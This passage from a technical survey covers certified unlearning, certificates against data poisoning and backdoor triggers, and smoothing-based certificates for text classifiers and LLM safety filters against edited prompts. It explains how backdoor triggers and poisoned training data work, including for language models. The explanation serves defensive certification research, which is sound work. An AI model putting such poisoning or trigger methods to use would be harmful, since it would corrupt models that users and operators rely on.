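Even a tiny leftover gradient can reveal the deleted point, because its direction depends on that point. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random term b·w to the training loss before any deletion. Anyone who sees a model can work out which b would make it the exact result of retraining. If the model came from an update, the true b differs from that value by the leftover gradient. An observer who doesn't know b can't tell whether the model was updated or retrained if both values of b are almost equally likely.

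Suppose the leftover gradient has length at most ε′. If b is Gaussian with standard deviation cε′/ε in each coordinate, the update satisfies (ε, δ)-certified removal with

δ = 1.5 · e^(−c²/2).

For δ = 0.0001, c is about 4.4. If the density of b instead falls off as e^(−(ε/ε′)‖b‖), the guarantee holds with δ = 0.

The developer chooses the noise before training, which fixes a budget for all later deletions. With standard deviation σ, the leftover gradients may total at most σε/c. The operator adds each request's bound to a running total and retrains with a fresh b once the total exceeds the budget. Handling requests one at a time uses less of the budget than batching them, because the worst-case bound for a batch of m deletions grows with m². If one deletion uses 1 unit of a 10-unit budget, the operator can process ten single deletions but only one batch of three.

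The worst-case bound is usually far too loose. Guo and colleagues also derive a bound from the actual data and update step. On handwritten digits, it was several orders of magnitude smaller than the worst-case bound, though still well above the true gradient left after the update. Removing oddly shaped digits used up much more of the budget than removing typical ones.

| Task | Model | Time to remove | Time to retrain |
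|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | Logistic regression | 0.04 s | 15.6 s |
| Photographs of scenes | Linear layer on public image features | 0.48 s | 124 s |
| Film reviews | Linear layer on public language features | 0.07 s | 61.5 s |
| House numbers | Linear layer on privately trained features | 0.27 s | 1.5 hours |

On the scenes, a model that supports more than 10,000 removals before retraining was 83.3% accurate, compared with 88.6% for one that supports none. In the second and third rows, the guarantee covers only the data used to train the linear layer. If someone's photograph was among the billion Instagram images used to train the feature extractor, it still influences the features even after its removal from the linear layer's data. For the house numbers, Guo and colleagues trained the extractor with differential privacy, so the guarantee covers the whole system. With ε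 of about 0.1 and support for ten removals, this system was 71.2% accurate, while a network trained entirely with differential privacy reached 22.7%.

For long sequences of deletions, *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of unlearning by what the operator may keep. In partial unlearning, the system keeps a hidden, unpublished model and starts the next deletion from it, while in perfect unlearning it must start from the last published model. A user who wants every trace erased from the operator's own computers needs perfect unlearning.

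### From closeness to a removal radius

Certified removal makes the updated model statistically close to a retrained one, but it doesn't guarantee that its predictions stay the same (see the first section). To prove that a prediction stays the same, we also need to know how far retraining can move the weights and how far the score is from zero.

For the linear model above, both are easy to get. After m deletions, the gradient of the remaining loss at the old weights has length at most 2mC, and the curvature is at least λ(n − m). The new minimum therefore lies within 2mC/(λ(n − m)) of the old one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sign of w·x stays the same if

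|w*·x| / ‖x‖ > 2mC / (λ(n − m)).

With 100,000 points, λ = 0.01, C = 1 and an input of length 1 whose score is 0.5, this holds for up to 249 deletions, so the removal radius is at least 249. The same bound covers insertions of points with length at most 1. The bound requires training to reach the exact minimum, and if the loss includes a random term, retraining must use the same term.

The Newton step gives a much tighter bound for one specified deletion. Dividing the leftover gradient of 0.1 by the curvature of about 1,000 shows that the updated weights lie within 0.0001 of the retrained ones. Suppose an input of length 1 has a score of 0.0012, and the update lowers it to 0.0005. The retrained score must be at least 0.0004, so it is still positive. The general bound allows a shift of 0.002 for a single deletion, so it can't rule out a negative score. For this class of models, an influence-based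 update therefore has a proven error bound.

In *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, Doikov and Koloskova (2026) prove a related bound in which the distance depends on how badly the retrained model predicts the deleted data. Deleting points that the retrained model predicts well therefore moves the weights very little. Doikov and Koloskova also add less noise in directions that many training points determine and more in directions that few do.

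All these bounds weaken quickly as regularisation decreases. If λ is ten times smaller, the general removal radius falls from 249 to 24 and the bound on the leftover gradient becomes a hundred times larger. But strong regularisation keeps the weights small and eventually reduces accuracy.

### As many parameters as data points

Guo and colleagues let the total regularisation grow with the dataset. If it stays fixed while the dataset size n grows, their worst-case bound grows roughly in proportion to n and soon becomes too loose to be useful. Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, find a similar weakness in later theory, which assumed that the loss on each point curves upwards at a fixed rate in every direction. In a linear model, one point adds curvature only along its own direction. The curvature in all other directions comes from its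 share of the regularisation, which is proportional to 1/n.

Zou and colleagues analyse the case where the number of parameters p grows in proportion to n. They relax the definition so that the guarantee may fail for a small share of possible datasets, and they add noise to the weights after the update. To satisfy the strict version of the definition, with δ = 0, they use Laplace noise, whose density falls off exponentially with its length. If the updated weights are within distance r of the retrained weights, this noise has a typical length of pr/ε.

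*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy et al., 2025) keeps the same update but changes the definition of certified unlearning. In the new definition, an adversary sees a model and has to decide whether it came from an update or from retraining. This must be at least as hard as telling a normal random number with mean 0 from one with mean ε, both with standard deviation 1. Gaussian noise with a typical length of only √p · r/ε meets this requirement. For 5,000 parameters, that is about 70 times shorter than under the earlier definition.

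The next table shows how these quantities scale for one deletion when p = n, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Newton steps | Noise | Distance r to hide | Shift in the score of a new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laplace | 1/√n | 1/ε |
| 2 | Laplace | 1/n | 1/(ε√n) |
| 1 | Gaussian | 1/√n | 1/(ε√n) |

After one step with Laplace noise, the error in the score doesn't shrink as the amount of data grows. A second step fixes this by making r small enough, and switching to Gaussian noise fixes it with only one step. In simulations with n = p between 500 and 5,000, Pandey and colleagues found that the error stayed flat with Laplace noise and fell roughly as 1/√p with Gaussian noise.

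The two papers don't contradict each other, because the Gaussian definition gives a weaker guarantee about rare events. Suppose ε = 0.75 and an adversary mistakes a retrained model for an updated one only once in a million tries. The adversary can then correctly identify an updated model at most about 2.1 times in a million under the strict definition, but up to about 31 times in a million under the Gaussian one. Few users would care about this difference, and the weaker guarantee requires much less noise.

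Neither guarantee is easy to establish for a particular dataset. The theorems assume that the data come from a well-behaved distribution, and finding the exact r requires comparing the update with retraining for every possible deletion. In their experiments, Zou and colleagues estimated r from a random sample of single deletions and scaled up the estimate.

### Noise matched to the deleted point

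Most methods add enough noise to hide the most influential point that anyone might delete. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) instead sets the noise for each deletion request. The method trains by gradient descent and, after a deletion, runs a few more noisy steps on the remaining data. At every training step, it records how far each point's gradient moved the weights. The noise is proportional to the sum of these movements for the deleted point, with earlier ones counting less if later steps shrink their effect. For training without noise on a smooth convex loss, this requires storing only one running total per training point. When training is noisy, the paper has a proof only for ridge regression, which is least squares with regularisation.

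The test used ridge regression to estimate depth in photographs of rooms, with 38,400 training points and 1,537 parameters. For the median point, the method needed 11 times less noise than a uniform level that covers every point, and for 98.9% of points it needed at most half that level. At a strict ε of 0.1, the typical error was still large for a room. It was between 0.8 and 3.0 metres for most of the deleted points, compared with 4.5 metres when one worst-case limit applied to every point.

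The same experiments showed a practical weakness of the Newton step, whose certificate assumes that training has reached the minimum. Any gradient left over from unfinished training adds to the error that must be hidden. After 1,000 training steps, the Newton certificate had an ε of about 4,000, which guarantees nothing, and it became competitive only after about 5,000 steps. The method of Benarroch and colleagues gave an ε between roughly 1 and 10 throughout, but their certificate covers only a single request, which may include several points, not a sequence of requests.

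### Newton steps in deep networks

A deep network's loss has directions in which it curves downwards, so a plain Newton step may move towards a maximum. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) adds damping, as practitioners do for influence functions, and then adds Gaussian noise. If Δ is a proved limit on the distance between the updated and the retrained weights, the noise in each parameter needs a standard deviation of

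σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 4.8Δ. In a network with a million parameters, the noise vector is about 4,800 times as long as the difference it must mask.

Nobody knows a useful Δ for a real network. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* limits the length of the weight vector to C, so any two allowed vectors are at most 2C apart. The resulting bound doesn't depend on how much data is deleted. The guarantee also requires a limit on how fast the loss's curvature changes anywhere in the allowed region, and it compares the update with the exact minimum of the loss on the remaining data, which retraining rarely reaches.

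Deletion requests are rarely a random sample, since many may come from one country or concern one sensitive topic. Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, show that such requests make a single Newton step less accurate and its error bound looser. They instead take several shorter steps, each inside a region where the quadratic approximation is reliable. Newton's method may also fail to converge when the retrained weights are far from the original ones, so *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (2024) chooses the damping automatically by penalising long steps.

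Guo and Cao need a Lipschitz constant for the gradient only inside these smaller regions, which is an improvement. But they suggest estimating it by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian. The estimate approaches the largest curvature at a single point from below. A proof requires an upper bound over the whole region, so a certificate built on this estimate could be false.

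### Noisy fine-tuning

In 2025, Koloskova and co-authors proposed a method that needs no such constants. The operator first scales the weights down to a length of at most C₀. The operator then trains the network on the remaining data for a fixed number of steps, cutting each gradient to a length of at most C₁ and adding Gaussian noise to every parameter. After the scaling, any two networks are at most 2C₀ apart, and the noisy steps gradually make them indistinguishable. The operator chooses C₀ and C₁, so the guarantee holds for any network and any loss.

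However, it can greatly reduce the network's accuracy. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied it to ViT-Tiny, a vision transformer with under six million parameters. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20%, and 300 further training steps without noise did not restore it.

Dolgova and Stich argue that the strength of the guarantee is partly to blame. It applies to any two starting points, including a trained network and a random one. Suppose the procedure with ε = 1 starts from the trained network and misses a target accuracy in 10% of runs. From random weights, it can then miss the target in at most about 27% of runs. If the procedure took far fewer steps than ordinary training, it would be a much faster way to train a network from scratch. So we shouldn't expect a procedure with a guarantee this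 broad to be both highly accurate and much faster than retraining.

Dolgova and Stich make two changes. The first splits the space of weights into perpendicular blocks and adds noise to one block at a time. The noise per parameter stays the same, but with ten blocks each step disturbs only a tenth of the space, and training can partly recover before noise is added to the next block. They prove that the privacy losses of the blocks add up to the same total guarantee. The second change replaces the worst-case distance 2C₀ with the actual distance between the trained network and a retrained one when both use the same random seed and data order.

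The experiments used a 4.36-million-parameter network for handwritten digits and two CIFAR-10 networks, ViT-Tiny and ResNet-18. After one whole class was deleted from CIFAR-10, the method reached 83.4% test accuracy in 0.85 minutes, while full retraining reached 86.1% in 46 minutes. After a random 10% of the data was deleted, accuracy recovered better than with ordinary noisy fine-tuning. Both methods used the measured distance in that comparison, so the improvement came from the blocks.

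The second change makes the guarantee depend again on a distance that nobody can compute. Dolgova and Stich estimate this distance from ten pairs of training runs and state their guarantee on the condition that the estimate holds. If all ten distances fall below some value, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 74% of such pairs do. Up to 26% could therefore exceed it, which is far more than the certificate's δ of 0.00001. If the estimate later proves too low, the operator can recalculate a weaker ε for the same network without repeating the update, but would still need a proven bound on the distance.

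## Can one guarantee cover changed training data and a changed input together?

Most of the certificates so far allow changes to the training data or to the input, but not to both. A backdoor attack changes both. The attacker adds altered examples to the training set, such as pictures of various animals that carry a faint pattern and the label "dog". A model trained on them classifies ordinary pictures correctly but labels a picture "dog" whenever someone adds the pattern, called the trigger. The trigger can also be a physical object. Sosnin and colleagues give the example of a lane-detection system that misreads road markings when a traffic cone is in view.

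### Why two separate proofs are not enough

With D′ for an altered dataset and x′ for an altered input, a joint guarantee states that

f_D′(x′) = f_D(x) for every D′ in T(D) and every x′ near x.

A data certificate proves that f_D′(x) = f_D(x), so it covers only unaltered inputs. An input certificate for a model trained on clean data proves only that f_D(x′) = f_D(x). A backdoor can still work when both equations hold, because neither involves f_D′(x′), the prediction when both the training data and the input have changed.

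An input certificate for the deployed model covers small triggers, because the proof applies to that model's weights whatever data produced them. But it doesn't show that poisoning left the prediction at x unchanged, or that a model trained on altered data would still be certified.

Two changes that are harmless separately can also flip a prediction when combined. Suppose a model predicts class A if w·x is above 1.7, with w = 1 and x = 2. Altered training data can move w to any value between 0.9 and 1.1, and an attacker can move x to any value between 1.8 and 2.2. Either change alone leaves the score at 1.8 or more, so both certificates hold. Together, the changes can lower the score to 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62, which flips the prediction.

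### Following every possible training run

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *FullCert*, gave the first deterministic guarantee against both kinds of change. They extended interval bound propagation, which carries ranges of values through a fixed network, to cover the whole training run. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, developed a closely related method. FullCert allows every training point to change slightly. Sosnin and colleagues limit how many points can change, but also allow new labels and arbitrary replacements.

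Both methods give each parameter an interval that contains its value in every training run the attacker could bring about. All runs start from the same parameters, so each interval begins as a single number. Every training step then has four parts:

1. Bound the network's outputs for each example in the batch, given the current parameter intervals.
2. Work backwards through the layers to bound each example's gradient.
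3. Bound the average gradient, assuming the attacker altered the k examples that matter most.
4. Subtract the learning rate times this average from the parameter, using the extreme values of both.

After the last training step, the intervals contain the parameters of every model that the allowed changes to the training data could have produced. A final pass bounds each class's score over all these parameters and all allowed inputs at once. If the lower bound for the predicted class is above the upper bound for every other class, no allowed combination of altered training data and trigger can change the prediction.

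### One step for a single weight

Suppose the batch has b examples, the learning rate is a, and the attacker can replace k examples with anything. A replacement could have an enormous gradient, so Sosnin and colleagues require clipping: training cuts every gradient value to between −c and c. Each replacement then changes the sum of the gradients by at most 2c. With k replacements, the average changes by at most 2kc/b, so the new weight lies within

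2akc/b

of its value without an attack. After one step, the interval is therefore at most 4akc/b wide.

Suppose a weight is 1 and a batch has four examples with gradients 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.4. Let c = 0.5, a = 0.1 and k = 1. Ordinary training moves the weight to 1.005. The attacker can raise it to at most 1.0225, by replacing the 0.2 with −0.5, or lower it to at least 0.9825, by replacing the −0.4 with 0.5. The interval is 0.04 wide, which is within the limit of 0.05.

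Doubling the batch size halves the limit if k stays the same. The proof allows k altered examples in every batch, but the attacker could put all the altered examples into one batch, so the guarantee for the whole dataset still covers only k altered examples.

Deletions and small changes to existing examples don't require clipping. In experiments by Sosnin and colleagues, deletions gave the tightest bounds because they add no new gradients. Sosnin and colleagues suggest in their 2025 paper that a company could keep using its old model for a while if it has received fewer deletion requests than the certificate allows and every answer the model gives is certified, since retraining would not change those answers.

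### Why the intervals keep widening

After the first training step, the gradient depends on a weight that could be anywhere in its interval. The update treats the weight and its gradient as independent, so the gradient's uncertainty always adds to the weight's. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) point out in *MIBP-Cert* that the intervals can therefore only grow, and that this often makes training with interval bounds diverge.

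Real training often narrows the gap between two runs with different starting weights. If the loss is (w − y)²/2, the gradient is w − y, and each step replaces w with (1 − a)w + ay, which multiplies the gap by 1 − a. Interval arithmetic instead multiplies the interval's width by 1 + a. With a = 0.1 and no further altered data, 50 steps shrink the true gap to about half a percent of its original size, while the computed interval becomes 117 times as wide.

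Other approximations also widen the intervals. The method picks the worst k examples separately for each parameter, although a real attacker must choose the same k for all of them. The bounds also loosen with depth, and they are especially loose for the usual loss in problems with many classes. To get useful guarantees, Sosnin and colleagues often had to train with larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual.

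### What the intervals can certify

Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on four tasks:

| Task | What they trained | Changes allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | Network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons | Small changes to as many as 10,000 examples, the whole batch | Still a useful limit on the error |
| Handwritten digits | Classifier on 32 computed features | Flipped labels | Fewer certified predictions than shard voting |
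| Retinal scans, normal or diseased | Last layer of a small image network | Changes of 0.02 to about 500 of 6,000 scans per batch, or about 600 flipped labels | Guaranteed accuracy falls to that of the model before fine-tuning |
| Steering angle from road images | Last layers of a driving network | Small changes to the target angles of up to 300 examples | Limits on the error and the predicted angle |

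In the last two tasks, Sosnin and colleagues assumed that the data used to train the earlier layers was clean, so the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data.

The tests of joint guarantees on the retinal scans used the same size limit for changes to the training scans and for the trigger. Even with no altered training data, a trigger limit of 0.009 per pixel brought certified accuracy below 50%. Allowing for the trigger alone thus made the proof fail for most scans, though a tighter verifier for the final pass might help.

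The method usually less than doubles training time. On the digits, it took seconds, while training the 3,000 models for shard voting took about 20 hours. But shard voting gave stronger guarantees at every number of flipped labels. On the electricity data, simulated attacks on 2,000 examples moved the parameters only slightly, while the proved intervals were much wider. Part of that gap may be due to the simplicity of the attacks.

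### Tighter bounds for tiny models

MIBP-Cert computes the exact range of each parameter after a single training step, given the parameters' intervals before that step. In the example with the loss (w − y)²/2, the computed interval would shrink. But the method has to solve two optimisation problems per parameter at every step, which would be two million per step for a network with a million parameters. It also keeps only the intervals between steps, so it loses information about how the parameters vary together.

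To measure how much this matters, Sosnin and colleagues trained a ten-parameter classifier on 128 points for 14 steps and let the attacker flip one label. The table gives the sum of the ten interval widths. The linear method replaces products and yes-or-no choices with straight-line bounds.

| Method | Steps treated together | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
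| Linear | 1 | 311.3 | 66 seconds |
| Linear | 14 | 207.7 | 157 seconds |
| Exact | 1 | 198.5 | 290 seconds |
| Exact | 5 | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Exact | 14 | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Treating each step exactly reduced the total width of the intervals by about 40%, while treating all 14 steps as one problem reduced it by 95%. Most of the excess width therefore came from discarding the relationships between parameters after each step. No method could narrow the intervals from the 14-step problem further, because some label flip produced each endpoint.

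Sosnin and colleagues explain that their exact 2026 method, described in the first section, can also cover backdoor attacks if the same optimisation problem also lets the test input vary. However, they tested it only on attacks without triggers.

### Networks of infinite width

Another approach avoids following the training steps by studying extremely wide networks. The neural tangent kernel measures the similarity of two inputs x and z by comparing how the network's score at each one responds to its parameters:

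K(x, z) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(z).

In the limit of infinitely wide layers, this kernel stays constant during training. With a suitable loss, the trained network is then equivalent to a support vector machine, which classifies a new input using a weighted sum of its similarities to the training points.

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) presents QPCert, a method that uses this equivalence. QPCert bounds the kernel's values over all allowed changes to the data, and then bounds the support vector machine's answer. Since the kernel also compares the test input with every training point, these bounds can cover a trigger in the test input. The attacker may change every labelled point by a limited amount. For small changes, the certificates came close to what the best attack achieved, but they were looser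 for large ones.

Flipped labels are easier to handle because the kernel depends only on the inputs, so it does not change. Later work that Sosnin and colleagues cite gives exact certificates for this case.

These proofs are all about the support vector machine, and they carry over exactly only to a network of infinite width. Certifying a real network would also require a bound on the difference between its predictions and those of the support vector machine. So far, this line of work has focused on networks for graph data, such as scientific papers linked by citations.

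### Adding noise to the training set and the input

Randomised smoothing can cover both changes if it adds noise to both the training set and the test input. RAB, a method by Weber and co-authors, trains many models, each on a training set with its own Gaussian noise, and gives each one a noisy copy of the test input. The training set and test input together form one long vector, so RAB can use the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, which holds for any function of a vector, including one that trains a network and then runs it. With two classes, the most common answer stays the same as long as the l2 length of all the changes together is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability of that answer under the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

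If the attacker adds a pattern of length d to m training images and to the test image, the total length is d√(m + 1). With σ = 1, p_A = 0.9 and d = 0.1, the guarantee covers up to 163 altered training images. But each vote requires a complete training run, and even if 1,000 models all agree, the guarantee can't cover a total length above 2.46σ at α = 0.001. Adding noise to the images also doesn't protect against altered labels, which requires randomly flipping labels as well.

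For black-and-white images, the noise can be random pixel flips. Lorenz and colleagues describe an early test of this kind by Binghui Wang and co-authors, who used 100 handwritten digits from two classes. The guarantee covered changes to two pixels across all the training images and the test image.

The Neyman–Pearson argument shows why such guarantees cover so few changes. If each pixel flips with probability 0.2, changing one pixel can lower a 90% vote to 60%, and changing two can lower it to 30%. To withstand two changes, the vote has to be above about 97%.

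BagFlip, by Zhang and co-authors, combines bagging with random flips in both the sampled training images and the test input. Suppose an attacker alters 60 of 60,000 training images and each model is trained on a random sample of 100. About 90.5% of the samples contain no altered image, so the vote falls by at most 9.5 points. A 98% vote could fall to 88.5%, and a one-pixel trigger could lower it to about 54%, which is still a majority. A full calculation would give a stronger guarantee, because the flips in the training samples also hide some of the alterations. According to Lorenz and colleagues, BagFlip works with categorical features but not with real-valued ones.

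### Verifying the model from each shard

PECAN combines shard voting with the verification of fixed networks. A verifier checks each shard's model to see whether any allowed trigger could change its vote. Among the models whose shards are unaltered, the verified votes stay fixed, while the unverified ones could go to any class. Let A be the number of verified votes for the leading class, B the number for the runner-up, and U the number of unverified votes. If m models change, the prediction stays the same as long as

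A − m > B + U + m.

In the earlier example, 250 models cast 150 votes for "cat", 60 for "dog" and 40 for other classes. Without a trigger, the certificate covered at least 44 insertions or removals. Suppose the verifier can confirm 120 of the votes for "cat", 40 for "dog" and 20 for other classes, which leaves 70 unverified. The condition becomes 120 − m > 110 + m, so the joint certificate covers only four insertions or removals.

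Plain voting cannot cover backdoors, because the trigger reaches all the models at once, but PECAN can, because it adds a verification step. The 2024 claim by Sosnin and colleagues that methods based on partitioning the data cannot cover backdoors is therefore too broad. PECAN's joint guarantee is sound and deterministic if its verifier is. However, every prediction needs one verification per shard. Training each model to be easy to verify would lower its accuracy, on top of the loss from training on a small shard.

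### Which models each method can reach

| Method | Training procedure | Training runs | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter intervals | Ordinary gradient training with a fixed seed and data order; clipping if the attacker can insert arbitrary points | One | Deterministic |
| Tangent kernel | Support vector machine, or an infinitely wide network | One | Deterministic |
| RAB and BagFlip | Any procedure, repeated on randomly altered data | Often hundreds or thousands | Probabilistic |
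| PECAN | Any procedure, repeated on each shard | One per shard | Deterministic with a deterministic verifier |

Only the interval methods certify a single finite network after something close to ordinary training, and their useful results come from small networks or the last layers of larger ones. RAB and BagFlip work with any architecture that is practical to train many times, but they certify the vote of all those models, not any single model. PECAN also needs networks that a verifier can handle.

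Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining parameter intervals with shard voting. Voting certificates assume that one altered training point can change a model's vote. If the intervals proved that a model keeps its vote after any single alteration in its shard, an attacker would need at least two altered points to change that vote. With such a proof for every model, the certificate would cover about twice as many alterations.

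Researchers have also applied these ideas to text. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) cites a 2023 method by Pei and co-authors that uses sharding and voting against trigger words in text classification, and a 2025 method by He and co-authors that uses random changes to the text. The paper's own certificates for generated text cover altered training data, but not an attacker who also changes the prompt. In its tests with practical backdoor attacks, voting among models trained on separate shards still lowered the success rate from 40–48% to below 6%, although no proof covers the trigger.

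## What can be certified about changes to a language model's prompt?

Gaussian noise suits images because a pixel value can change by any small amount, but a prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens, which can't. Developers can instead add the noise to the vectors that a language model uses to represent tokens, but the certificate then covers only small changes to those vectors. Replacing a word usually changes the vectors by a large amount, and inserting a word changes the number of vectors. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues point out in *AdaptDel* (2025) that such certificates typically fail to cover even one inserted or deleted word.

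Certificates for text measure changes by counting edits instead. The simplest measure is the number of replaced words in a text of fixed length. Edit distance is the smallest number of replacements, insertions and deletions that turns one text into the other. Some guarantees cover only tokens added at the end of a prompt. The noise must suit the measure, so it randomly hides, replaces or deletes words. The smoothed classifier still returns the most common answer, and sampling still estimates the vote, so the only new step is calculating how far an edit can move the vote.

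### Hiding most of the words

Suppose a text has n words. For each noisy copy, we keep s of them at random, hide the others behind a mask symbol, and ask the classifier for a label. Someone then replaces r of the words. If a mask hides all r of them, the old and new texts look identical behind it and get the same label. So the vote can move only on masks that keep at least one changed word, and the share of such masks is

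Δ = 1 − C(n − r, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of n. The leading class loses at most Δ and any other class gains at most Δ, so the prediction stays the same if the lead is more than 2Δ.

If a mask keeps 4 words of a 20-word sentence, it keeps any given word with probability 4/20, so Δ is 0.2 for one changed word. With two classes, the winner needs more than 70% of the vote for the prediction to be certified. For two changed words, Δ is 0.37 and the winner needs more than 87%. For three, Δ is 0.51 and even a unanimous vote is not enough.

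Keeping more words helps the classifier but weakens the proof. With 10 of the 20 words kept, a single change gives a Δ of 0.5, which is too large to certify even a unanimous vote. Long texts are easier to certify because a small share of their words can be informative enough. If a classifier can label a 200-word review from ten random words, a unanimous vote guarantees that the prediction is stable under 13 changed words.

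### Deleting words instead

The masking proof covers only replaced words, because an inserted word shifts the later ones and lengthens the text. Random deletion covers insertions too. Suppose the noise deletes each word with probability 0.9, and someone inserts one word. In 90% of the copies the noise deletes the new word, and the remaining text has the same distribution as before the insertion. A vote of 80% can therefore fall no lower than 0.9 × 80% = 72%. The lower limit is (0.8 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 78%, if a word is removed, and 70% if a word is replaced.

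A single deletion rate works poorly for texts of very different lengths. Deleting 90% of the words leaves 100 words of a 1,000-word review but only two words of a 20-word one. AdaptDel deletes a larger share of longer texts, so that roughly the same number of words remains. This raises the same problem as picking σ separately for each image, because inserting a word changes the text's length and therefore its deletion rate. Huang and colleagues therefore prove bounds that compare votes under two different rates. Because the rate depends only on length, they need to check only the numbers of insertions, deletions and replacements, not every possible edited text. A second version, AdaptDel+, tunes the number of remaining words separately for each range of lengths.

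They tested both versions with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that they fine-tuned on the shortened texts. Each cell below shows the accuracy and the average certified radius in words, where a misclassified text has a radius of 0. The masking method hides 90% of the words, and the fixed-deletion method deletes 90% of them.

| Task | Average length | Accuracy without noise | Masking | Fixed deletion | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
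|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings (Yelp) | 134 words | 69.3% | 57.2%, 0.61 | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 words | 93.5% | 86.9%, 2.33 | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| Spam emails | 228 words | 98.0% | 97.7%, 5.09 | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| Unreliable news | 270 words | 99.2% | 97.9%, 4.83 | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

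The masking radii cover only replaced words, while the others cover all three kinds of edit. The task affects the results more than the method does. Almost any handful of words is enough to identify spam, so AdaptDel was still 97.7% accurate with a setting that leaves about 11 words of an average email. Star ratings depend on finer detail, and the average radius for them stays below one word. Deletion is also faster than masking because the model processes shorter texts. AdaptDel took two to four seconds to certify one text, compared with 9 to 15 seconds for masking.

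### Readable copies, weaker proofs

A sentence with most of its words missing is hard for even a good model to classify. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to keep the noisy copies readable. They ask a language model to cut the text down to its most important words, then replace a random selection of these with synonyms. They group the copies by meaning and count only the votes from the largest group. With ChatGPT-3.5 as the classifier, they report average radii of 1.58 words for sentences from film reviews, 3.51 for news topics and 1.16 for mathematical word problems, compared with 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 for plain masking.

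These radii are estimates, not proofs. The method multiplies Δ by a factor γ, the largest chance that the label changes when a copy contains a changed word. Nobody can measure γ for every possible change, so Wang and colleagues substitute the winning class's share of the vote. This assumes that a copy's label is independent of whether the copy contains a changed word, but an attacker would pick words for which the two are closely linked.

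The method has other gaps. It appears to look up synonyms of the hidden words, and if so, a changed word can still influence the copies that should hide it. Dropping the copies outside the largest group can inflate the vote, just as discarding noisy images did. The radius also counts changes to the shortened text, but changing one word in the original text could alter which words the language model keeps.

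### Filling a knapsack

*Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives one method of proof for any kind of random noise, so masking, replacement and deletion don't each need their own. Each text the noise could produce has one probability if the noise starts from the original prompt and another if it starts from the edited prompt. Suppose a safety filter labels a share p of the noisy copies of the original "harmful". We don't know which texts these are, so we assume the worst filter consistent with p, as in the proof for Gaussian noise.

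Finding this worst filter is a knapsack problem. The texts are the items, their probabilities under the original prompt are the weights, and the bag holds a total weight of p. As before, the texts with the lowest ratio of edited to original probability go in first, with a fraction of the last one if needed to fill the bag. Their total probability under the edited prompt is the lowest possible vote.

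The list is far too long to write out, but texts with the same ratio can share one entry. Suppose the noise masks each token with probability β, and someone changes d tokens. With probability β^d the mask hides all of them, and the ratio is 1. Every other masked text shows a token that the edited prompt no longer contains, so its ratio is 0. These texts go into the bag first, and the vote can fall from p to

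p − (1 − β^d).

If the noise replaces tokens with random ones instead of masking them, any text can arise from any prompt, so no ratio is exactly 0. Chen and colleagues prove that the radius is at least as large as with masking for the same p. The advantage disappears as the vocabulary grows, and language models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens or more.

### A filter with a very low threshold

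Chen and colleagues applied this to filters that block harmful requests, using a language model as the base classifier. With β = 0.25, the bound is at most 25% after a single change, so a majority vote could not certify anything. The filter therefore blocks a request when the share of "harmful" votes exceeds a much lower threshold. Delattre and colleagues, who adopted the same threshold, give it as 0.000046, or about one noisy copy in 22,000.

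The largest possible radius under masking is then the largest d for which β^d exceeds the threshold. The table compares this radius with the average number of appended tokens that Chen and colleagues certified for a filter based on Llama-3-8B.

| β | Largest possible radius, masking | Average radius, masking | Average radius, random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 3.87 | 3.72 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 6.57 | 6.41 |
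| 0.5 | 14 | 12.35 | 11.47 |

(The paper's abstract attributes the 6.41 to GPT-4o.) The averages are close to the limit, so β and the threshold largely determine the radius. Random replacement does slightly worse here despite its better bound, presumably because random words disrupt the model's output more than masks do.

Because the threshold is so low, an operator would have to run the filter on tens of thousands of copies of each request to notice when one in 22,000 triggers it. A harmless request must almost never trigger the filter on any of its copies. Chen and colleagues wrote a cautious prompt for the filter and report no false alarms on several collections of ordinary requests.

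With GPT-4o and β = 0.1, the average certified radius for changes anywhere in the request was 2.02 tokens. Even a perfect filter could not do much better, because changing a word or two can make a harmful request harmless. Chen and colleagues put this limit at 2.12 tokens for their collection of short requests. The certificates fall further short of the limit for longer requests.

### Changing text and image together

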